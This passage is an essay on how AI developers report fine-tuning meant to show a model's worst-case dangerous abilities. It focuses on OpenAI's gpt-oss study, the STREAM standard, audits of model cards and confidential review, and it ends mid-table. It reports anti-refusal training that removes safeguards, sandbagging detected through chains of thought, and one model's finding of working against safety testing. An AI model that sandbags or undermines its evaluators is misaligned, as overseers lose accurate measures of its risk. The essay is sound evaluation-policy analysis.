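OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already do with open models. Wallace and colleagues compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, two of which came out during the work. On most tests, at least one of these models scored close to gpt-oss, but on TroubleshootingBench gpt-oss beat all three by a statistically significant margin, both before and after fine-tuning. The team had not fine-tuned the rival models or given them the same tools, so it probably underestimated what they could do and overestimated what gpt-oss added. Greenblatt found this part of the evidence fairly strong but thought the absolute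 level of risk mattered more, because a developer can always point to a rival that is nearly as capable.

### Training for cybersecurity

For the cybersecurity run, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges from public competitions. These were high-school and collegiate problems plus a set without a difficulty label, and they covered skills including cryptography, web attacks and the analysis of compiled programs. The model worked in an isolated terminal with hacking tools already installed. The team kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

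It also set aside Cybench, a public collection of similar challenges, for early stopping. To limit overfitting, developers who use early stopping score a model during training on problems it isn't learning from, and end training when the score no longer improves. Early stopping is the only stopping rule in either document. The paper doesn't specify how often the team checked the score or how long it waited for an improvement before stopping.

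The model could browse the web, so it might have looked up solutions to the challenges, as OpenAI's deep research model sometimes had. The team asked o3 a few times to list every website that carried a solution or the source code for each challenge, and blocked every site it listed. The team also blocked any page containing a challenge's hidden text and most pages naming a challenge. The team saw no cheating.

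After this training, the score on professional challenges rose only slightly, by an amount within the margin of error, and OpenAI put the fine-tuned model three percentage points below o3. These scores count a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. The paper describes its error bars as 95 percent intervals, but they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which makes them 90 percent intervals. Correcting this would only widen the bars, so the finding of no clear improvement stands.

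The team also tested whether the model could carry out a whole attack in five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. No model completed any of them without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that models sometimes succeeded with hints, but OpenAI reports in the model card that none did, even when given a rough plan. Neither document explains the difference.

Anti-refusal training couldn't help in cybersecurity because the original model never refused these tasks. Browsing also helped little, because even after training the model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of cases, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4 percent. Most failures had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misread the output of its tools, ignored hints or gave up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that cybersecurity training failed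 to fix this, since gpt-oss already had extensive training in working through long tasks. But a better scaffold than the simple one the team used might reduce misread tool output and poor time management.

### The other methods, and the estimate of 367 attempts

The team tried three additions to reinforcement learning, and none raised the cybersecurity score by more than four points:

- **Imitation.** A precursor of o3 solved some of the training challenges, and gpt-oss learned from the successful attempts. In a second version, gpt-oss first reworded each message in its own style.
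- **Choosing between actions.** At each step the model proposed several possible commands and then picked the one it thought best.
- **Repeated attempts.** The model tried each challenge many times, and one success was enough.

In the password-locked experiments, a few good demonstrations often restored an ability that a model already had. Training gpt-oss to imitate demonstrations from a stronger model had no effect, which is modest evidence that gpt-oss had little hidden skill.

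To estimate how far repeated attempts could go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here *k* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the percentage of challenges solved at least once. The exponent α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and if it is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones. The team used this curve to estimate that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75 percent of the professional challenges.

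The paper doesn't report the fitted values of *p* and α or a margin of error for the 367, so nobody can use the text to check the extrapolation. It's also unclear why the team chose 75 percent. The chart's caption refers to a "professional human level" of 50 percent, but according to the main text, the team had no human baseline for cybersecurity.

How reassuring the number is depends on the attack. Hundreds of failed attempts would probably expose someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed. But the authors acknowledge that a well-resourced attacker could afford that many attempts when privately searching open-source code for flaws. The attacker they imagine has a seven-figure computing budget.

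### The limits the researchers admit

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training data was "still relatively small-scale" and missed some skills. For example, it contained many cryptography challenges but no real zero-days (flaws still unknown to the software's maker). Their scaffolds gave the model little more than a browser or a terminal, although other researchers have had better results with systems that track progress and divide a task among several agents. Specialist software or a combination of several models might also have helped.

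OpenAI's team also points out that many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, and that reinforcement learning may be a poor way to add knowledge. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's original training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. An attacker could put such material back with further pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, but the team didn't try this.

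OpenAI did run a related comparison with o4-mini, which performs about as well as gpt-oss on general tests but had the full biology datasets. After both models received the same anti-refusal training, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore get no quick gains from training gpt-oss on more biology text. However, the comparison concerns the halved datasets and gives little evidence about the documents that the filter removed altogether. Greenblatt guessed that the filtering did very little but gave a 40 percent chance that it had a big effect. If it did, restoring the missing material could help an attacker more than anything the team tested.

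The tests are also imperfect stand-ins for real attacks, and some scores have error margins several points wide. A commenter on Greenblatt's post who had laboratory experience argued that written questions cover only some of the skills needed, since much depends on practical skills such as holding a pipette without contaminating a sample. Another commenter thought the risk was lower than the scores suggested, because gpt-oss seemed tuned to well-known benchmarks and did worse on private ones.

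OpenAI's own language reflects these doubts. In the model card, it describes the biology test conditions as "designed to test the upper-bound capabilities of the model", but says the cybersecurity results are probably "lower bounds" because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing open models, because a series of releases could reach High or Critical even if each model were barely more dangerous than the last.

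### What OpenAI left out

The table sets the two accounts against the facts a reader needs in order to judge a run.

| Fact | Biology run | Cybersecurity run |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the training data | Public sets named; internal and synthetic sets described in a phrase or two | Public competitions named, with the types of challenge |
| Size of the training data | Not given for the internal and synthetic sets | 264 challenges |
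| Closeness of the data to the test | Some similar tasks; overlap not measured | Same kind of challenge at easier levels |
| Training budget | Not given | Not given |
| Training method | Reinforcement learning with web browsing | Reinforcement learning with a terminal and web browsing |
| Stopping rule | Not given | Early stopping on Cybench |
| Shape of the score curve | One chart; number of steps not stated in the text | Not discussed |
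| Threshold | Expert baselines given; full criteria for High not published | Not given |

Wallace and colleagues don't say what OpenAI spent on the fine-tuning, in dollars or GPU-hours. The omission is easy to miss because the paper does give a seven-figure sum, but that is what the imagined attacker could spend, and OpenAI's run may have cost far less. The model card lists clearer assumptions about the cost of adversarial fine-tuning among the changes OpenAI made after outside review, but an appendix to the card leaves "future cost estimates" for follow-up. The card does give the computing time for the model's original training, so OpenAI was willing to publish that kind of figure.

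Wallace and colleagues also don't state how many steps the biology run took or why training ended. They include a chart of scores during training, with a horizontal axis that the caption describes as linear in the number of steps. The caption discusses Gryphon Free Response, where much of the rise came from the model ceasing to refuse. For the tests on which the model fell short, it refers readers to the final scores. The most useful curve would be the one for protocol debugging, which could show whether the model was still improving when the team stopped.

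Anyone can count the questions in the public biology datasets, but the paper omits the size of the synthetic set of faulty protocols, which was aimed at the model's most important weakness. It also omits the training settings and the proportions in which the team mixed its sources. OpenAI reports only that it consulted its own researchers on the best settings and changed them where necessary. The filtering of the original training data is just as hard to assess. A commenter on Greenblatt's post complained that OpenAI hadn't indicated how much data it removed or how much effort it put in, and thought a company could share far more without giving away trade secrets.

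Some of the vagueness is deliberate. Wallace and colleagues considered whether their paper might teach attackers how to do this kind of training, and decided it was worth publishing because they shared "only high-level details". They also kept the fine-tuned weights private. They don't say whether the same concern is why they left out totals such as GPU-hours or the number of examples. OpenAI did show METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang unpublished details of the datasets.

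### How the claim changed afterwards

The paper later appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The abstract describes the training in the same words as before but ends differently. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the conference version, they write that the results led them to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". The new ending makes a claim about the effects of the release, while the old one described how OpenAI used the experiments. The new claim is narrower than saying that nobody could train gpt-oss to High, because a model can add little to existing dangers and still be dangerous.

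OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models it made by fine-tuning gpt-oss to classify content according to a written policy. In the technical report for these models, OpenAI says it added no biological or cybersecurity data in training and concludes that its earlier worst-case estimate covers them too. The reasoning is fair if the original estimate was right, because an attacker who starts from gpt-oss could do similar training. If the original fine-tuning run stopped too early or used too little data, the estimate is also too low for the new models.

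## The case for publishing the details

An upper-bound claim depends on how hard the developer tried. Outsiders can judge that by repeating the training or by reading a detailed account of it. Anyone with enough money and skill can try to repeat OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss, but nobody outside the company can do the same with Astra while its weights stay private. For closed models, the published account is the only evidence most readers will have, and several researchers have argued that developers publish too little for it to be worth much.

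### The versions nobody reported testing

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), Steven Adler, who helped lead OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing before he left the company, wrote that he couldn't tell from the public reports whether OpenAI was keeping its promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models. OpenAI had made that promise in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Adler called the plan "truly laudable" and wrote that no other company had committed to as much. He was concerned with what he called task-specific versions, which are given domain training to show how far a developer can push a single dangerous ability, such as designing a new bioweapon.

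OpenAI's phrase "custom post-training" was too vague to show whether it had trained its models on dangerous skills. As a result, OpenAI got no credit if it had, and nobody could hold it to its promise if it hadn't. Adler wanted all the leading developers to test task-specific versions of their models, and he suggested that companies unwilling to do this could still make smaller improvements.

In April 2025 OpenAI narrowed the promise to models whose weights it plans to release. Fortune (2025) reported that Adler accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was happy overall to see the framework updated. The narrower promise is easier to check because readers know when to expect such training. OpenAI published its paper on gpt-oss four months later. But readers no longer have any reason to expect an account of such training for closed models.

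One commenter on Adler's post had been on a team that began working on dangerous-capability testing in 2022. He warned his colleagues then that the tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of them. They agreed and expected that it would. Almost three years later, he was surprised that fine-tuning still wasn't the norm.

Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist at release, because users later build better scaffolds. Adler accepted the point about scaffolds but replied that companies sometimes already have versions specialised for a particular field, and don't seem to test those either. Testing them would take no extra training, so the cost of a custom training run can't be the reason for leaving them out.

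### What outsiders have caught

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, argued more broadly in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually fail to explain why their results indicate safety. Google DeepMind, for instance, concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in biology and related fields, but it published results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did better in three simulated networks than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them, but it gave no figure for Opus 4.

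Stein-Perlman also argued that companies draw less capability out of their models in testing than users will, and share too little for outsiders to tell how much less. His best evidence comes from tests that somebody ran or scored a second time. Meta's model scored 5 percent on one set of cybersecurity tests, and 100 percent when other researchers redid them with better elicitation. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, while METR had already got 0.51 from its predecessor.

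These cases show that errors can be very large, but not how common large errors are. Stein-Perlman describes the examples as cherry-picked, because the public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. Anthropic had warned that its RE-Bench scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, so part of that gap may come from differences in the set-up. Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities even after the better elicitation, so Meta's conclusion was right, although its own test couldn't support it.

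None of the three cases involves fine-tuning, but in each, someone discovered the low score because they could repeat the test or score it again. Outsiders can't do that with a private training run on a closed model, so a mistake of the same size could go unnoticed for much longer.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests in chemistry and biology, gives an example that does involve training. In OpenAI's card for its o1 model, the version with safety measures scored higher on two such tests than the version without them. McCaslin and colleagues take this as a sign that training a model to be helpful-only can make it worse at the task. If they are right, tests of the version meant to show the model's full ability understated it. Chance or another difference between the versions could also explain the result, but readers can raise the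 question only because OpenAI published both scores.

The research group FAR.AI argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that every company should publish results from tests with and without safeguards. It found gaps in what the leading companies reported and singled out OpenAI's account of o1 as the most transparent. A company could fully meet FAR.AI's request without ever training a model on a dangerous skill.

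### A standard for what to report

In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Adler said that companies "very rarely" share enough detail about scaffolding for outsiders to tell how much it affected a result. At OpenAI, his team found that GPT-3.5 often failed tests because it misplaced brackets when writing structured data. Simple software could have corrected these errors, which partly accounted for the low scores. Adler wanted developers to agree on what to measure and how. By comparison, he said he would be surprised to learn that Toyota, Honda and Ford had each built very different crash-test dummies and reported slightly different things about them.

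STREAM is an attempt to reach agreement on reporting. Its authors work at organisations including METR, SecureBio, Stanford and the AI policy research centre GovAI, and they consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. They compare it to the reporting guidelines that medical journals use for clinical trials. As an example of what can happen without good reporting, they cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

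The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. Three cover the threat a test relates to, nine cover how the developer built and graded the test, three cover elicitation, three cover the model's scores, five cover the human or other baseline, and five cover the developer's interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives; for example, a test graded by people has to meet different criteria from one graded by a model.

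Each criterion has a list of minimum requirements and a longer list for full credit. A report earns half a point if it meets all the minimum requirements, and a full point if it also includes all or most of the rest. McCaslin and colleagues don't think a report gives outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests independently unless it gets full marks on every criterion.

Two features of the standard affect how it would apply to elicitation fine-tuning. It covers only the reporting, so a company could earn full marks for a candid description of a weak training run. It also counts only what appears in the model report itself. OpenAI put most of its detail about training gpt-oss in a separate paper, so the model card would get credit only for the parts it repeats. This rule would penalize a company that had published more than its rivals, but readers shouldn't have to assemble the evidence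 from several documents, and important facts get lost when they do.

### What STREAM requires on fine-tuning

Fine-tuning comes under criterion 3(iii), which covers everything the developer did to bring out the model's full ability. To meet the minimum, a report must describe how the developer prompted the model and sampled its answers (one attempt or the best of five, for instance). It must also state whether the model had tools or a scaffold, and whether the developer fine-tuned it for the tests.

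Full credit requires more detail on all of these, including how the developer designed the prompts and what limits it set on time or tokens. STREAM's main text also requires a description of the fine-tuning dataset. The paper cites Adler's point that a reader learns much less from the words "custom fine-tuning" than from the type of data and the methods.

The scoring rubric in the appendix is looser. A developer only has to describe briefly "the dataset and/or methods used for fine-tuning", so a sentence such as "we used reinforcement learning on biology problems" might be enough. The rubric has no item for the training budget or the stopping rule. The limits on time and tokens apply to the model's work on the test questions, not to its training.

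The table compares the rubric with the facts a reader needs in order to judge a training run.

| Fact | What the rubric requires for full credit |
|---|---|
| Source of the training data | A brief description of the dataset or the methods |
| Size of the training data | Nothing |
| Closeness of the data to the test | Whether the developer checked the model's training data for test content, and what it found |
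| Training budget | Nothing |
| Training method | A brief description of the dataset or the methods |
| Stopping rule | Nothing |
| Shape of the score curve | Nothing |
| Threshold | The score that would count as strong evidence, the reason for choosing it, and when the developer set it |

Developers can easily avoid giving even the brief description. A report needs only "all or most" of the seven details listed under this criterion for full credit, so it could leave out the fine-tuning description and still earn the point. The minimum requirement to disclose fine-tuning is also weak, because it applies only where a developer did fine-tune, and a grader has no way to know if a developer did so without reporting it. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this problem with all their conditional requirements.

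Their sample answers show the same priorities. The sample answer for elicitation lists prompts, databases, calculators and the hours that staff spent, but describes no fine-tuning. The document's best example of a fine-tuning disclosure is instead about an imaginary model that a developer has trained to grade answers. In one sentence, it gives the number of training examples (2,847), describes them as question-and-answer pairs graded by experts, and confirms that none came from the current test. A similar sentence about an elicitation run would cover three rows of the table.

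The standard gives no reason for leaving out the budget and the stopping rule. Its authors did want to avoid burdening safety teams, and they changed or dropped criteria that the people they consulted considered sensitive. They knew about reporting compute, since they cite a checklist by Paskov, Byun and colleagues that asks evaluators to specify their compute budgets. The most likely reason for the omission is that few developers were training models for these tests, so a standard meant to get companies to describe their existing practice would naturally concentrate on prompts and tools.

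Other parts of STREAM would help a reader assess an upper-bound claim. For full credit on one criterion, a developer has to confirm whether it has published the most worrying score it obtained under any conditions. A company that had trained a stronger version and reported only the weaker one would have to admit it or lie. Another criterion requires the developer to state how much improved techniques might raise the model's performance over the next three to six months, and over the next 12 to 24 months if the weights will be public. Outsiders could later compare that forecast with what users managed to do.

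### The audit of three reports

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all worked on STREAM. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), they applied it to three reports from the spring of 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 (specifically Opus 4) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these three partly because the reports were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship models, or too little on chemistry and biology to compare.

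For most tests, two analysts graded the report separately and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where they could and occasionally by majority vote. Only one analyst made the initial assessment of the Gemini report, because time was short. The authors sent their findings to the companies' safety teams, invited objections and considered them before finalising the grades. The paper's main text doesn't describe any company's response.

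Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. (The total is 23 rather than 28, apparently because alternative criteria were merged.) No single report came close to meeting 16, even partly. OpenAI's best result was on ProtocolQA, where it at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 8 of 22 on its long-form biology questions. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

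Elicitation was among the seven criteria that no report met, even in part. Reed and colleagues write that many reports give some basic information about it, but a report must cover every item in the minimum to get half a point. The result is therefore weak evidence about fine-tuning in particular. OpenAI's o3 card mentioned custom post-training, which is roughly what the minimum requires on fine-tuning, but it would still have failed if it had left out how OpenAI prompted the model. A separate grade for fine-tuning would have been more useful here.

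The audit gives better evidence of how much a missing detail can change a reader's view. All three companies used versions of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory work. OpenAI's version required models to choose one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version that required them to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35 percent. OpenAI's results had suggested no progress, probably because the easier format no longer showed the difference between the models. OpenAI stated which format it used, so readers who knew the test could work out what had happened. SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it.

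Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the rest. The virology comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test than the model had. Still, Google DeepMind's chart alone showed only that the model was somewhat better than its predecessors, not that it was performing at about the level of experts.

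Reed and colleagues acknowledge that three reports from a few months of 2025 may not represent the industry, that other kinds of risk may show a different pattern, and that reasonable people could grade some items differently. The critics are also a small group with ties to one another. Adler and Stein-Perlman both gave feedback on STREAM, and Stein-Perlman thanked Adler for suggestions on his own post. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be, but anyone can check most of their specific claims against the published reports.

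### What later reviews add

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, compares eight AI companies on a range of safety measures. One measure, *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), concerns whether outsiders can train a model's safeguards away. It records whether a company protects the weights of its best models, whether it has released the weights of others, and whether it lets customers fine-tune. Although its title mentions fine-tuning, it does not assess whether the company fine-tuned a model to see how dangerous it could become.

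The indicator does help identify the people an upper-bound claim has to cover. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI let customers train o4-mini with reinforcement learning. It also let them train three versions of GPT-4.1 with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. Anthropic offered supervised fine-tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model. So customers could train o4-mini, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, with the kind of method OpenAI later used on gpt-oss, though on OpenAI's servers and under its rules.

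*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research organisation Simula, summarises a 2026 review of Anthropic's system card for the two models. The reviewers compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest results, because these depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, private methods, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Similar practices were common at the other companies. Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared with competitors' and about test questions that had leaked into the training data, although it had stopped disclosing some details about the leaks.

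The summary does not discuss elicitation fine-tuning, but its reasons for failed reproduction would apply even more strongly there, since outsiders would lack the trained model as well as the software. Simula also criticised a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying the user. An independent tester could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model can do.

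The reviewers' sharpest criticism was about emphasis. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test and evaluate it. Anthropic included this finding in the card, but under a reassuring headline, where a hurried reader could easily have missed it. It took someone with the time to compare several long documents to point out how serious the finding was.

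### Whether outside readers improve decisions inside companies

Supporters of fuller reporting expect it to help the developers too. McCaslin and colleagues believe errors and misjudgements are more likely because companies publish model reports on tight commercial schedules and several teams may run and interpret tests at once. Reed and colleagues note that several developers already share many details with chosen organisations, such as government institutes. Reed's group wants a wider pool of reviewers because the science is young and more kinds of expert could suggest improvements.

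In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Adler said he had seen outsiders criticise one of OpenAI's biology results, arguing that a different statistical test would have made it significant. He didn't feel qualified to say which test was right, but he found it worrying that the conclusion could depend on that choice. The critics needed OpenAI's figures to make their argument, and outsiders need similar detail to criticise training. A virologist who reads that a developer trained only on multiple-choice questions can object that laboratory troubleshooting was missing, but the phrase "custom post-training" doesn't give enough detail for such an objection.

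STREAM requires a developer to disclose parts of its own deliberations, including how long its staff had to consider the results before release, what evidence would have led it to a higher risk rating, and whether notable disagreements arose. In STREAM's hypothetical example, three of eight team members dispute the rating, and one of them wants four to six more weeks of attacks on the model. An employee's objection that a training run ended too soon might carry more weight if the company expected to publish it. That is plausible, but neither STREAM nor the audit tests it.

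Companies also watch one another. Adler recalled that when a rival decided to allow some use of its models without a particular guardrail, OpenAI took this into account in deciding whether to do the same. He was describing how competition lowers standards, and he warned against relying on it to raise them. Reed and colleagues are more hopeful about reporting, where copying a rival takes little effort. Google DeepMind labelled the margins of error on its virology results but left out the human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human scores but didn't label the margins of error. Each could fix its omission with a few lines of text.

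OpenAI's later cards offer mixed evidence that criticism improves disclosure. In 2025, Stein-Perlman asked companies to say what results would change their minds, as did Reed and colleagues. By September 2026, OpenAI was publishing a numerical threshold for every biology test of Astra. The timing is consistent with a response to these requests, although OpenAI may have had other reasons. But its general description of elicitation became vaguer over the same period, despite Adler's complaint and the audit's poor grades for elicitation.

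Stein-Perlman himself doesn't expect test results to have a large effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions, and he isn't convinced that they inform governments either. If he is right, better reporting would correct the public record without making anyone safer. On elicitation fine-tuning, the clearest evidence against him is OpenAI's statement that the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

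## The case for publishing an outline and showing reviewers the rest

A developer can publish an outline of a training run, show the rest to a few outside experts under a confidentiality agreement, and let them report what they made of it. This lets it keep some details private without asking for blind trust. OpenAI did roughly this with gpt-oss when it asked three outside parties to criticise its malicious fine-tuning method in private before it published the paper. Some of the reasons for this option are good, though people who complain about thin system cards tend to overlook it.

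### Reasons for keeping details back

A full account of how to make a model dangerous could serve as instructions for doing so. To address this worry, Wallace and colleagues said they had shared only "high-level details", but they didn't say which further details they would have considered dangerous. The worry is more serious for open-weight models than for closed ones, because anyone who reads the account can also download the model it applies to. The upper-bound claim also matters most for open-weight models.

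At least one government endorses withholding some details. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's department for innovation and industry, recommends "selective disclosure", which means leaving out sensitive details if sharing them could enable misuse, compromise safety or make a test less valid. Publishing test questions can make a test less valid even if nobody misuses them, because later models may learn the answers in training. OpenAI has kept its tacit-knowledge test unpublished, and publishing the related training material might make the test less valid for future models. But the Canadian guidance also asks evaluators to document their datasets and methods openly, so it doesn't justify a one-line description.

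Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold details. Wallace and colleagues used the software that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, so competitors could learn a good deal about how OpenAI makes its products from a complete list of settings, rewards and data proportions. Requiring full publication could backfire. A developer that had to reveal its best training methods whenever it used them in a safety test might use worse ones, or skip the test, and a test must use the best methods available to support an upper-bound claim. McCaslin and colleagues, whose STREAM standard is the most detailed proposal for fuller reporting, accept the concern about secrecy and tried not to ask for anything that would "reveal proprietary methods".

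The best argument for confidential review is that experts can see things that no company could put online. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company has given outside testers early versions of its models and versions with fewer safeguards. It let several organisations read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, which helped them spot sandbagging. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, it invited specialists to run their own biological scenarios from start to finish on a helpful-only model. A system card can only describe such things, while someone with access can also ask follow-up questions, or read the transcripts and notice that the model failed because a tool was broken.

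### Attestation

STREAM lets a developer leave sensitive details out of its public report without losing marks if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and confirms in the report that it has done so. The independent party must then publish an attestation that it saw the details and found them adequate. When a developer can prove that it tried hard enough to elicit a model's capabilities only by revealing sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues ask for "third party attestations of elicitation rigor".

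The attestation has to concern the specific information the developer withheld, so a sentence in a system card thanking outside experts for their feedback wouldn't count. For a fine-tuning run, someone would have to write that they had seen, for example, the training budget and the score curve, and considered the training thorough. But the developer decides what is sensitive. STREAM lets it use an attestation whenever it reasonably believes that publishing a detail would not be in the public interest.

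With attestation, readers have to trust the reviewer instead of the developer. That helps only if they know what the reviewer saw, how long the reviewer had, and whether the developer could edit the verdict. Attestation also creates work for organisations that do reviews. Staff of METR and SecureBio helped to write STREAM, and both organisations reviewed OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. They probably know as much about the subject as anyone outside the companies, but they aren't neutral about whether outside review is a good idea.

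### Which details would help an attacker

The hazard argument is much stronger for some of the missing facts than for others. McCaslin and colleagues say developers shouldn't publish information such as detailed instructions for acquiring chemical or biological weapons, details of critical steps in an attack, and little-known facts about specific pathogens. A training set on tacit laboratory knowledge could easily contain some of this, but disclosing the number of training examples, the number of GPU-hours or the rule for ending the run could not reveal any of it.

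Academics who study such attacks already publish comparable figures. Wallace and colleagues themselves cite "a long line of work" on disabling refusals through further training and other means. An appendix to *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) lists the base model, dataset and number of epochs (passes through the training data) for its harmful fine-tuning runs. The researchers replicated these runs from earlier papers, which suggests that those papers were specific enough to follow.

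The comparison is imperfect because these researchers trained models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the company can watch customers and cut them off. Their training also aimed to corrupt a model's behaviour, not to teach it biology. A developer could reasonably argue that figures for a biology run on an open-weight model are more sensitive, but it would still need to explain how an attacker would use them.

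Publishing the totals could encourage attackers, but only if the model is fairly easy to make dangerous, and the developer claims that it isn't. If it is easy, a small group might learn that a run costs $20,000 and that it could afford to try, or see from a score curve still rising at the end that more training was likely to pay off. If the developer's claim is true, attackers would mostly learn from the same figures that a team of experts spent a lot of money and got nowhere. A curve that is too dangerous to publish would probably also refute the upper-bound claim.

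Trade secrecy is a somewhat better reason for withholding the totals, because publishing them alongside scores might hint at how efficient OpenAI's training software is. But OpenAI published the computing time for the original training of gpt-oss, which was presumably of more interest to competitors.

Withholding the figures also has a downside for safety. Wallace and colleagues hoped their approach would guide other developers who want to release open-weight models. Another company can copy the general plan from the paper, but it can't find out how much training OpenAI considered enough.

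### How the gpt-oss review worked

OpenAI chose three reviewers: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who has co-written several papers on AI agents that exploit software flaws. Together they covered both domains in which OpenAI trained the model.

OpenAI asked the reviewers for a methodology review, which assesses how a test was designed and run, rather than an independent rerun. It later explained that the experiments were expensive and required infrastructure and expertise "not commonly available outside of major AI labs". An outside attempt would therefore probably have revealed little about the worst case. This is a fair point about reviewers, but it fits poorly with the paper, because the attacker Wallace and colleagues imagine has both the infrastructure and the expertise. If such attackers are realistic, a well-funded reviewer could exist too. If hardly anyone outside the big companies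 could do the work, that is a substantial reason to believe the upper-bound claim, at least for now, and OpenAI could have argued it openly.

According to METR, OpenAI initially gave the reviewers three things:

- an early draft of the paper, with the method and preliminary results
- a detailed description of the training data and of the specific tasks
- transcripts of a fine-tuned model taking the tests

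The second item goes well beyond what the public has seen. Neither METR nor OpenAI mentions a training budget, a stopping rule or score curves when describing the materials, though the draft may have contained some of this. OpenAI also held a one-hour question-and-answer session with the paper's authors. The process took several weeks.

The preliminary results and transcripts came from o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI had first tried the method. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss in light of the recommendations. This order let the reviewers improve the experiment while there was still time, but it also meant that they had examined only a trial run on a different model. When METR later assessed whether OpenAI had followed its advice, it relied on the published paper and on what OpenAI told it. METR doesn't mention receiving transcripts or data descriptions for the final run,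 so it may not have known much more than an attentive member of the public about the run that mattered for the release. SecureBio was better placed, since it also ran its own tests on the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

### What the reviewers could not ask for

OpenAI required each recommendation to concern either better elicitation or additional tests, to be relevant to catastrophic risk, and to be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed recommendations about safeguards, which is presumably why METR made one.

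A time limit is understandable when a release is near, but this one, at just under three weeks, favoured quick improvements over important ones. Commissioning a large new set of problems from specialists would probably have taken longer. Putting the filtered biology documents back and continuing the model's pre-training might have too. Wallace and colleagues admit both gaps. The reviewers may well have thought of them too, but under the guidelines they had little reason to raise either.

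METR also lists questions outside its remit, including the model's overall capabilities and the merits of releasing the weights. OpenAI didn't ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the company's own definition allowed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then releases the new weights. Other people could develop those weights further, so no single actor would need both large resources and malicious intent.

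### The recommendations

The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. METR made 17 of the 22: seven on elicitation, six on additional tests, three requests for other information and one about safeguards. OpenAI counts nine of METR's 17 as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight (five on elicitation, two on tests and one request for information). The most likely explanation for the difference is METR's request for clear criteria for High capability, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR regards as only partly addressed.

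The urgent items are harder to reconcile. METR marked six of its recommendations as urgent, which leaves six for SecureBio and Kang. But if METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other two reviewers made only five in total. Probably some recommendations came from more than one reviewer, and OpenAI counted each of these once.

METR's six urgent requests had the following results.

| What METR asked for | What OpenAI did | METR's assessment |
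|---|---|---|
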